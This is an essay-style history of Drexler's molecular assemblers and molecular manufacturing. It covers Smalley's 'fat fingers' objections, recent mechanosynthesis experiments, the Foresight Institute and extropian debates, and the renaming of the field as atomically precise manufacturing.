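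For large products, Drexler proposed a factory that would take in small organic molecules and sort them. "Molecular mills" would then use belts and rollers to bring reactive groups into contact with workpieces, with each station repeating a single reaction. The mills would make blocks up to a micrometre across, and manipulators would join these into larger blocks. Drexler called this "convergent assembly". The full system has ten stages, each with larger and slower machines than the last. No single machine in the factory could copy itself, although *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that the whole factory could make another if it could make all of its own parts. Drexler described this factory more than a decade before he publicly gave up the free-floating replicator.

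### Checking the headline claims

Drexler opened the book with a list of abilities that he considered physically possible and practically realizable. One was to assemble a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). He supported this in chapter 14 with a factory calculation in which a one-kilogram system makes a one-kilogram product in about an hour.

A rough count gives a similar answer. A device that places a million atoms a second, a rate also on the list, places 3.6 billion in an hour, so building a kilogram in that time takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ devices. If each has the mass of the manipulator arm, together they weigh little more than a gram. The doubt is about the rest of the factory. Rintamaki checked the opening list against later chapters and remained sceptical of this claim, because nobody is close to convergent assembly and researchers have found more kinds of friction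 in nanomechanical computers than Drexler allowed for.

Drexler listed electric motors handling 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre, or a billion watts per cubic centimetre, and cooling that could remove 100,000 watts of heat per cubic centimetre. A solid block of such motors would overheat unless it wasted less than one part in 10,000 of its power, so the motor figure only makes sense for a single microscopic motor. Rintamaki also looked for the calculation behind the figure of 10¹⁶ computer instructions per second per watt and found only the conclusion.

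### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known criticism of Drexler's machines came from Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a ball-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, he wrote that Drexler's nanometre-scale robots would never arrive.

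Smalley argued that a reaction depends on all the atoms near the one being added, so a robot would need a separate arm to control each of them. Because the arms are themselves made of atoms, they wouldn't all fit in a space one nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would stick to the arm carrying it, so the robot often couldn't release it in the right place. Hal Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, posted excerpts to a mailing list and remarked that they contained nothing really new for people who knew Smalley's criticisms.

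Smalley had already made both objections in 1997, in a Los Angeles Times interview with David Pescovitz, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. He estimated that a typical reaction involves 10 or 20 atoms, each able to move in three directions, so the robot would have to control up to 60 motions. But he thought it could build with atoms if its fingertip carried a catalyst or an enzyme. By 2001 he was calling self-replicating mechanical nanobots impossible.

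Drexler replied in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. In the exchange that Rudy Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Drexler explained that an assembler would position reactive molecules. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else needs to hold them. An illustration printed with the exchange shows how a tool could release its carbon atoms after they bond to the workpiece. The tool twists by 90 degrees to break one bond and pulls to break another.

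Drexler had said that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", did not need fingers. Smalley replied that assemblers using enzymes would need water, and that water-based chemistry can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. If they worked without water, Drexler would have to explain a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Smalley overstated the need for water, since chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes also work in organic solvents. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Machines would repeatedly bring the reactants together in the right position and keep them away from anything else they might react with. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would have to change the conditions or choose another product.

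In the letter that ended the exchange, Smalley wrote that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions and products that would work reliably was anything but "a very, very short list". This was his best objection, and it doesn't depend on his earlier "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" arguments. Drexler had argued in *Nanosystems* that the list would be long, but his argument rested on calculation.

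Smalley and Drexler were partly arguing about different machines. Smalley's assembler was a free-moving robot that picked up single atoms and copied itself. Drexler's was a device for positioning molecules, and by 2003 he was defending the idea of a factory. Smalley did not invent the self-copying sense of "assembler", which MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* attributed to nanotechnology researchers. Drexler later told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that building "atom by atom" was a technically inaccurate popularization, but his own popular books had encouraged it. Clearer definitions would have answered Smalley's objection about the assembler's fingers, but the two would still have disagreed about how many reactions a dry machine could perform.

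### Doubts about surfaces and missing parts

Richard Jones, who read the book more closely than most critics, called it carefully written in his weblog post *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* and found no obvious errors that would invalidate it. He objected that many vital components remained "black boxes", with a function but no worked-out design. He repeated his doubts about surface forces and thermal motion, which he expected to be most serious outside a cold vacuum, and noted that nobody had shown how to get from soft, protein-like machines to hard ones.

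Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist who worked with probe microscopes, added a more specific worry in the comments. He regarded individual reactions as the "machine language" of the technology and thought Drexler had not examined them in enough detail. Atoms at a bare surface have unused bonds and often shift position to form new ones, so a half-built part might change shape before the next piece arrived. Moriarty approved of Drexler's choice of diamond because a hydrogen coating keeps its surface atoms in place, and few other materials are as stable. He also pointed out that nobody had yet demonstrated a single mechanosynthetic step of the kind described in *Nanosystems*.

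A committee of the US National Academies reached a similar view in 2006. The encyclopedia article *Molecular assembler*, on the site Knowledge, quotes the committee's conclusion that no one could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speeds that such systems would eventually achieve. The committee recommended funding experiments.

### What experiments have shown

Researchers could move single atoms before *Nanosystems* appeared. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface at 4 K. Xenon hardly forms bonds, so moving the atoms involved little chemistry. In 2003 a Japanese group pulled single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back, at 78 K, using only the pressure of a microscope tip. Rintamaki considers this one of the most important experiments in the field, although the group used an ordinary tip instead of a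 designed molecular tool.

Chemists gave the word "assembler" another meaning in 2017. David Leigh's group built a molecule with an arm that moves a second molecule between reactive sites, and they could program it to make any of four versions of a product that differ in the arrangement of their atoms in space. *Nature* ran a commentary titled "A molecular assembler". Drexler's assembler, by contrast, was supposed to make a wide range of structures.

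The closest match to Drexler's proposal comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures the current across the gap. The company's researchers reverse this arrangement by standing tall molecules on a silicon surface and moving a flat silicon chip above them, so that each molecule acts as both the microscope's tip and a tool for changing the chip. In August 2025 they described tools that carry one of the smallest possible carbon building blocks, a carbon atom with two hydrogens, according to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025). *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) reports that they pulled a hydrogen atom off the chip by mechanical contact.

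Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, then added carbon. Their tool is a small diamond-like cage on three legs, with a germanium atom at the top holding two carbon atoms under an iodine cap. They exposed two silicon atoms on a hydrogen-covered chip and removed the cap with a voltage. With the voltage off, they brought the chip and tool together in steps of 0.05 nanometres until a bond formed. When they pulled the two apart, the bond to germanium broke and the carbon pair stayed on the chip. They could then attach a second pair to the first, making a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before. They repeated each step of one building sequence many times at 4 K:

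| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the steps are independent, the whole sequence would succeed on the first attempt about 70 percent of the time. The researchers also arranged nine pairs in an X.

On bare silicon the same tool was much less reliable. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that the tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts and in many of the others pulled out a silicon atom instead. The germanium-carbon and silicon-carbon bonds are almost equally strong, so it was hard to predict which would break. They made another tool with shorter legs and carbon in place of germanium. Its stronger top bond held, and the tool removed a silicon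 atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K.

Future Timeline (2026) reports that Damian Allis, who worked on the study, connected the results directly with Drexler's 1986 proposal. The results answer part of Smalley's case, because the tools form selected bonds in a vacuum without enzymes, water or extra "fingers", and release what they carry when the chemist has chosen the right bond to break. The essay *Mechanosynthesis*, published by Biostasis, also treats the results as the start of an experimental answer to the dispute. They meet Moriarty's challenge too, since Drexler's chapter on mechanosynthesis covers removing atoms, adding reactive carbon groups and breaking bonds by pulling.

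Moriarty's worry about surfaces also proved justified. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, some of the remaining atoms spontaneously paired up in new positions. Cowie and colleagues got more predictable results by keeping the rest of the surface covered with hydrogen, which is consistent with Moriarty's point about diamond.

The list of reactions is still short, and the experiments remain far from the performance Drexler calculated. Each tool molecule delivers one piece, and the researchers then move the chip to a fresh one, while the arm Drexler designed was meant to perform a million operations a second at room temperature. Even 163 successes without a failure show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 2 percent, while his minimal system needed an error rate of no more than one in 100 million.

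## How the words were used in the 1990s, and why they were replaced

People had taken up Drexler's vocabulary well before *Nanosystems* gave it a basis in physics. Surviving newsletters, glossaries, prize rules and mailing-list archives from those years show what people meant by the words and what they hoped for, but not whether anyone can build the machines.

### The Foresight Institute

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that society's chances would be better if "a sound set of ideas has been hammered out" before the public noticed the coming breakthroughs. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) quotes that passage to explain why the institute was founded in 1986. By 1988, the institute had a newsletter, hundreds of letters from readers and an advisory board that included Marvin Minsky. Drexler had also taught a ten-week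 course on nanotechnology to about fifty students at Stanford.

The lead article in Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No 4* (1988) shows how seriously its members took machines that did not exist. Christine Peterson, an officer of the institute, proposed a "BioArchive" of frozen tissue from endangered species, which future nanotechnology could use to restore the species. Since future machines would sort the samples, a helicopter could collect them by dragging a rake through the rainforest canopy. Workers could freeze the leaf fragments without identifying them, or grind up and mix the samples to save space. The San Diego Zoo was already freezing tissue, which made sense without nanotechnology, but grinding up unidentified samples made sense only if the sorting machines were eventually built.

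The Foresight Institute's newsletter also used "assembler" loosely. In *Foresight Update No 10* (1990), the columnist Russell Mills suggested thinking of chemical catalysts as "rudimentary assemblers", slightly programmable through acidity and temperature. He also reported an MIT experiment in which methane molecules bonded to a nickel surface if they hit it fast enough, and wrote that this "confirms the assembler concepts" in Drexler's book. The experiment showed that force can drive a reaction, but the molecules arrived in a beam and landed at random spots, while an assembler was supposed to put them in a chosen place.

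### The 1991 glossary

*Unbounding the Future*, which Drexler wrote with Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, has its own glossary, which the Foresight Institute has put online. Several entries differ from those of 1986:

| Word | 1986 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Assembler | A molecular machine that can be programmed to build virtually any molecular structure | A general-purpose device that guides chemical reactions by positioning molecules |
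| Replicator | Something that gets itself copied, such as a gene, or that makes a copy of itself | A system that can build copies of itself, given raw materials and energy |
| Nanotechnology | Building to complex atomic specifications by manipulating individual atoms and molecules | "See Molecular nanotechnology": thorough, inexpensive control of the structure of matter, molecule by molecule |

The new definition of "assembler" describes how the machine works and drops the phrase "virtually any". "Replicator" has lost the meaning Drexler took from Dawkins. A strand of RNA copied in a test tube no longer qualifies, because it doesn't build anything. The change to "nanotechnology" is odder, because low cost is now part of the definition. In 1986 cheap production was a prediction about the technology, but under the 1991 wording, an expensive way of building things molecule by molecule would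 not count as molecular nanotechnology.

The later glossary's entry for "gray goo" is "See Star Trek scenario", in which someone builds dangerous self-replicating devices "that spread disastrously". The new name did not catch on. The glossary also omits "cell repair machine" and "biostasis", which were both in the 1986 glossary. Its nearest entries are "cell surgery" and "molecular repair". These changes fit the more sober vocabulary Drexler was adopting for *Nanosystems*.

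### A prize and a set of safety rules

In November 1995 the institute announced the Feynman Grand Prize, $250,000 for the first people to build two devices. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the rules and describes the prize as an effort to encourage work on the first nanoassembler. One device is a robotic arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres on a side. It must position things to within 0.1 nanometres and, for one minute, make at least 1,000 accurate movements a second, a thousandth of the speed Drexler had assumed in 1986. The other is a computing device half as wide that adds two 8-bit numbers and shows the answer as a pattern of raised bumps. Entrants must supply 32 copies of each, but neither device has to copy itself. Nobody has won the prize because no one has yet built such an arm.

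Hal Finney objected in *Feynman Grand Prize comments* (1996) that the required bumps would disqualify a purely electronic adder, even though Drexler had always said that his mechanical computers were only meant to prove that very small computers were possible. Another reader answered that the bias was deliberate, since an electronic adder might do nothing to advance assemblers. Finney's better objection, made in reply, was that anyone who could build the required arm could already build almost anything of that size, so a scale model of the Eiffel Tower would have tested ability just as well. As an incentive, the prize rested on the assumption that researchers would first make a few devices with probe microscopes and then use them to build a self-copying assembler. Finney preferred Drexler's original route through proteins, because biotechnology could make useful quantities of material from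 the start.

The Foresight Institute also wrote safety rules, the *Foresight Guidelines*. Drexler, Merkle, Peterson and nine others met in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and the first public version appeared in June 2000. The 2004 version called self-copying machines unnecessary for molecular manufacturing but theoretically feasible. It recommended that anyone who built one make it depend on something unavailable in nature, such as a special material or outside instructions. It also recommended encoding the machine's stored instructions so that any copying error would make them unreadable, which would prevent the machine from evolving.

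These precautions are sensible, but they do not quite match the definition of a replicator, which requires the machine to contain its own instructions. The rules recommend outside instructions as a way to make replicators safe, yet a machine that depends on them is not a replicator under this definition. Merkle's "gutless wonders", which would copy themselves by following broadcast instructions, are therefore excluded. Compliance was voluntary, and developers scored themselves from 0 to 5.

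### Cell repair machines and biostasis

Supporters of cryonics, the practice of freezing people after legal death in the hope that future doctors can revive them, had adopted the word "nanotechnology" before *Engines of Creation* came out. The May 1985 issue of the movement's magazine, *Cryonics* 6(5), introduced a technical paper on the subject by Conrad Schneiker and said that if civilization was to survive and grow, "it will need nanotechnology".

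Drexler's book gave these readers a mechanism, the "cell repair machine", which would combine nanocomputers with molecular sensors and tools. It would enter a damaged cell, compare the cell's structures with healthy ones and rebuild what was broken. Drexler used "biostasis" to mean preserving a body's cells and tissues, by freezing or chemical treatment, well enough for such machines to restore them later.

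This argument works only if the preserved tissue retains enough of its original structure to show how to repair it, and if someone builds the machines. Drexler never designed a cell repair machine in as much detail as the manipulator arm, and *Nanosystems* does not contain one. Supporters of cryonics could reply that they didn't need certainty. Bostrom (1998), in *What is Transhumanism?*, thought that even a 5 or 10 percent chance of success could make a cryonics contract rational for people who could afford it and greatly valued staying alive. He did not say how to estimate that chance.

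In September 1992, a sceptic on the discussion group sci.nanotech complained that its members were relying on a miracle. Rob Jellinghaus, a programmer, replied that a sizable part of the nanotechnology community expected advanced machines to repair the damage from freezing. When asked for a demonstration of self-copying machines, he pointed to biotechnology companies as examples, because he took nanotechnology to mean "control of the structure of matter at a molecular level". That definition is broad enough to include existing biotechnology, which proves nothing about assemblers. Drexler's supporters later accused other researchers of stretching the word in much the same way.

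### Extropians and transhumanists

In *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990), the journalist Simson Garfinkel wrote of "today's cult of Nanotechnology", with *Engines of Creation* as its manifesto. The extropians, a mostly libertarian circle who wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits, came closer than most to fitting this description, although they disagreed with each other too much to be a cult. Reboil's *Extropy* lists the contents of their magazine, which ran to 17 issues between 1988 and 1996. Contributors wrote about nanocomputers, about "utility fog" (a cloud of tiny robots that could link up to imitate solid objects), and, in a forum that included Drexler, about "nanarchy" (automated police and defence systems). The magazine led to an email list in 1991 and a conference in 1994, according to *The Extropian Creed*.

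Transhumanism is the wider movement to improve human beings through technology. Bostrom, then a young philosopher, became one of its main organisers, and assemblers are central to his 1998 introduction. He defined them as devices that could position atoms individually to build almost any structure chemistry permits, "including exact copies of themselves", and said they would make almost any product "dirt-cheap (but perfectly clean)". Drexler had encouraged such hopes in his popular books, but the machinery in *Nanosystems* was different from this self-copying, atom-by-atom assembler, which Smalley would soon attack.

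Bostrom was more cautious about how to build the first assembler, a problem he called "very hard to solve". He thought it might be built in the first few decades of the twenty-first century.

Bostrom also applied the idea of the replicator to space. Once a self-sustaining colony could send out probes to found more colonies, he wrote, an "exponentially self-replicating process" could spread through millions of galaxies, though it would take an extremely long time. The process could not stay exponential for long. Probes have a maximum speed, so the volume they can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth would eventually exceed that limit.

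In a draft for the first Transhumanist FAQ, posted in August 1998, Bostrom wrote that nanotechnology could also be used for "uploading", or transferring a mind to a computer, by scanning the connections of a brain. He thought this should work for cryonics patients whose brains were sufficiently intact. Uploading would therefore depend on the ability of Drexler's disassembler to record the structure of what it took apart, which Drexler had left largely unexplained.

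Some extropians thought artificial intelligence would overtake all of this. In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote to a technologist who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*, and copied the message to the list. He expected a "singularity", the point at which machines smarter than people take over progress, in about 2025. Computers then performed 10¹² operations a second, and he put the brain at 10¹⁷. Closing a gap of 100,000 takes nearly 17 doublings, or 25 years at one doubling every 18 months. After that, computers would do the research themselves, so each doubling would take half as long as the one before:

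18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months,

when computing power would become infinite. Human history would end before nanotechnology became familiar. Yudkowsky admitted in the same message that the argument was "totally implausible" as it stood, and compared it to assuming that a dish of bacteria would outweigh the world in four days. Drexler had attached a similar caveat to his replicator estimate.

Other members worried about defence. Drexler had proposed "active shields", automatic systems that would guard against dangerous replicators without being useful for attack. Mark Grant (1997), in *POLITICS*, imagined everyone owning "numerous layers" of them, and thought this safer than a ban that fanatics could evade. That August, Bostrom asked the list whether anyone had studied whether such shields could work. He accepted that a stable world with nanotechnology might be possible, but feared there might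 be no survivable way to reach it.

### Objections from inside

By 1998, Extropians had been raising serious objections to molecular nanotechnology for years, usually about engineering rather than physical law. Yet in a discussion that year, one member complained that nobody had offered a significant theoretical objection.

Szabo (1994), in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*, credited Tim May, a former Intel physicist, with one of the best objections to self-copying machines. Designing a machine that works correctly at every step from raw materials to a finished copy is much harder than counting its atoms and operations, as Drexler had done to estimate copying times. Szabo, a computer scientist who wrote for *Extropy*, added that every part of a self-copier must be made by some other part. A difficult joint may need an extra tool, which needs parts of its own, so closing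 the last one percent of the gaps might open more. He suspected that no arrangement of, say, 10 million carbon atoms could copy itself in practice. He expected instead fast molecular robots that made one class of products and could not reproduce. He admitted that nobody had a good theory of how complex a self-copier must be, so the argument gave reason for doubt but did not prove that self-copying was impossible.

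The economist Robin Hanson criticized the popular idea that assemblers could build things without detailed designs, calling it a "Santa Claus machine". Chris Hibbert explained the objection in July 2000. A swarm of assemblers thrown into a river could not build a bridge unless someone had decided where the road should go, how deep to sink the supports and how much wind to allow for. The promised abundance therefore required either many human designers or very capable AI. Drexler had seen the need for better design tools, and the 1991 glossary has an entry for "automated engineering", but enthusiasts often assumed that assemblers would do the design work themselves.

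Drexler's forecast that the first assemblers were 10 to 25 years away was another weak point. Peter McCluskey found it reasonable, but wrote in November 1998 that he knew of no serious published analysis behind it. Drexler simply said he could not imagine that 20 years of work would still be left 20 years later. Counted from McCluskey's message, the 25 years ended in 2023, and no assembler had been built.

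Some members mainly disliked the tone. Damien Sullivan complained in 1996 of "messianic MNT fervor". Bryan Moss wrote in 1998 that chapters in Drexler's popular books about reviving extinct species and repairing the Earth could put readers off the whole idea. He thought such things might be possible but that it was premature to promise them without considering the economics.

### How "nanotechnology" widened

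The older sense of "nanotechnology", from Taniguchi's precision machining, never disappeared. By 1990 a journal called *Nanotechnology* was reporting on a Japanese project to make very smooth surfaces and X-ray mirrors. The Foresight Institute's newsletter cited it as a sign that progress "toward nanotechnology should be rapid", so the newsletter was also treating ordinary nanoscale work as relevant to nanotechnology. In the same issue, Drexler distinguished his goal from such work by calling it "advanced molecular nanotechnology".

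*First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology* (Merkle, 1989) announced the institute's first conference, for about 150 invited guests. The institute did not yet need the word "molecular" in the conference's name, but by 2000 it was calling the series the Foresight Conferences on Molecular Nanotechnology.

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a US research programme, in 2000. It defined nanotechnology by size, as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, where unusual properties make new uses possible. Under this definition, a fine powder could qualify as nanotechnology. Foresight Institute's *An Overview of Nanotechnology* reports that most of the money did not go towards atomically precise manufacturing, and mentions an inventory from early 2011 that listed 1,014 consumer products whose manufacturers called them nanotechnology.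 According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. J. Storrs “Josh” Hall*, Hall, who founded sci.nanotech, continued to reserve "real nanotechnology" for molecular machines, as opposed to re-branded "films and powders".

Researchers also had a reason to distance themselves from Drexler. A few months after Clinton's announcement, Joy (2000), a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. His article reached far more people than the extropians had. Chemists soon told reporters that the idea of a molecular assembler was "anathema" and that a self-replicating nanometre-scale robot made no sense. Peterson replied, in a commentary from the Foresight Institute, that the chemists were attacking a proposal "that no one is making". Drexler had made a very similar proposal in 1986, so her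 reply was fair only to his later work.

### Two accounts of the split

Drexler argued in a 2004 article, *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding*, that his version of Feynman's idea had made the word "nanotechnology" exciting. By his account, specialists from many fields then applied the word to unrelated research and formed a coalition to win funding. The coalition's leaders feared that public alarm would threaten the money, so they tried to exclude the idea that had made the word famous. Two years later, in the new preface to *Engines of Creation*, he said that molecular manufacturing had become "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States. There he put more of the blame on a public misconception that began with a misreading of his book.

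Many scientists, and historians who have talked to them, say instead that nobody took the field away from Drexler, because most of it came from several lines of research that owed little to him or to Feynman. IBM researchers invented the scanning tunnelling microscope for studying surfaces, and chemists found buckminsterfullerene while investigating carbon clusters. When Toumey asked leading figures in nanotechnology about Feynman's talk, the microscope's inventors told him the talk had not influenced them.

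The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because one is mostly about the research and the other about the word. The second account better explains where the instruments and materials came from, while Drexler has a better case on publicity. Foresight Institute's *A Short History of Nanotechnology* credits a copy of *Engines of Creation* given to administrators at Rice University with prompting the first university nanotechnology centre. If the institute's own claim is right, Drexler's book helped to start nanotechnology at the university where Smalley worked. As Baum noted, Smalley, a leading advocate of a national programme, also thought the potential benefits were almost limitless, but his conception of nanotechnology had no assemblers. None of this shows that officials rejected molecular manufacturing to protect their budgets, and many chemists sincerely thought it wouldn't work.

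### The replacement names

By 2003 Drexler was ready to give up "nanotechnology" as the name for his own idea. In *From Nanotech to Zettatech*, a paper for a Royal Society working group, he recommended following general usage and applying the word to anything with important nanoscale features. One advantage was that computer chips would then count, which would make sweeping fears of nanotechnology look absurd. He proposed calling his own idea "zettatechnology", from the prefix for 10²¹, roughly the number of separately designed parts he expected in a large product. A kilogram of carbon divided into that many parts would have about 50,000 atoms in each.

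"Zettatechnology" described something that ordinary nanoscale research could not do, but few people adopted it. Drexler's circle kept using "molecular manufacturing" and also tried "productive nanosystems", which appeared in the title of a technology roadmap that the Foresight Institute and the research organisation Battelle produced between 2005 and 2007. Drexler eventually settled on "atomically precise manufacturing", or APM, the main term in his 2013 book *Radical Abundance*.

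The new name avoids "nano" and doesn't mention assemblers or copying. But "atomically precise" doesn't distinguish Drexler's idea from ordinary chemistry, which has always worked with atomic precision, as the institute's overview notes. Every molecule of aspirin has the same atoms in the same places, so "manufacturing" has to convey the rest of his idea, that machines would build large and complicated objects this way. The phrase is still easier to use in a laboratory than "assembler" was, and the researchers in Ottawa put "atomically precise" in the titles of their papers.

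Self-copying also remains one of the institute's aims. Foresight Institute's *1989*, a recent look back at its first conference, divides Drexler's vision into molecular machines, which are now a subject for Nobel Prizes, and "autogenous, self-reproducing systems", which remain "the frontier".
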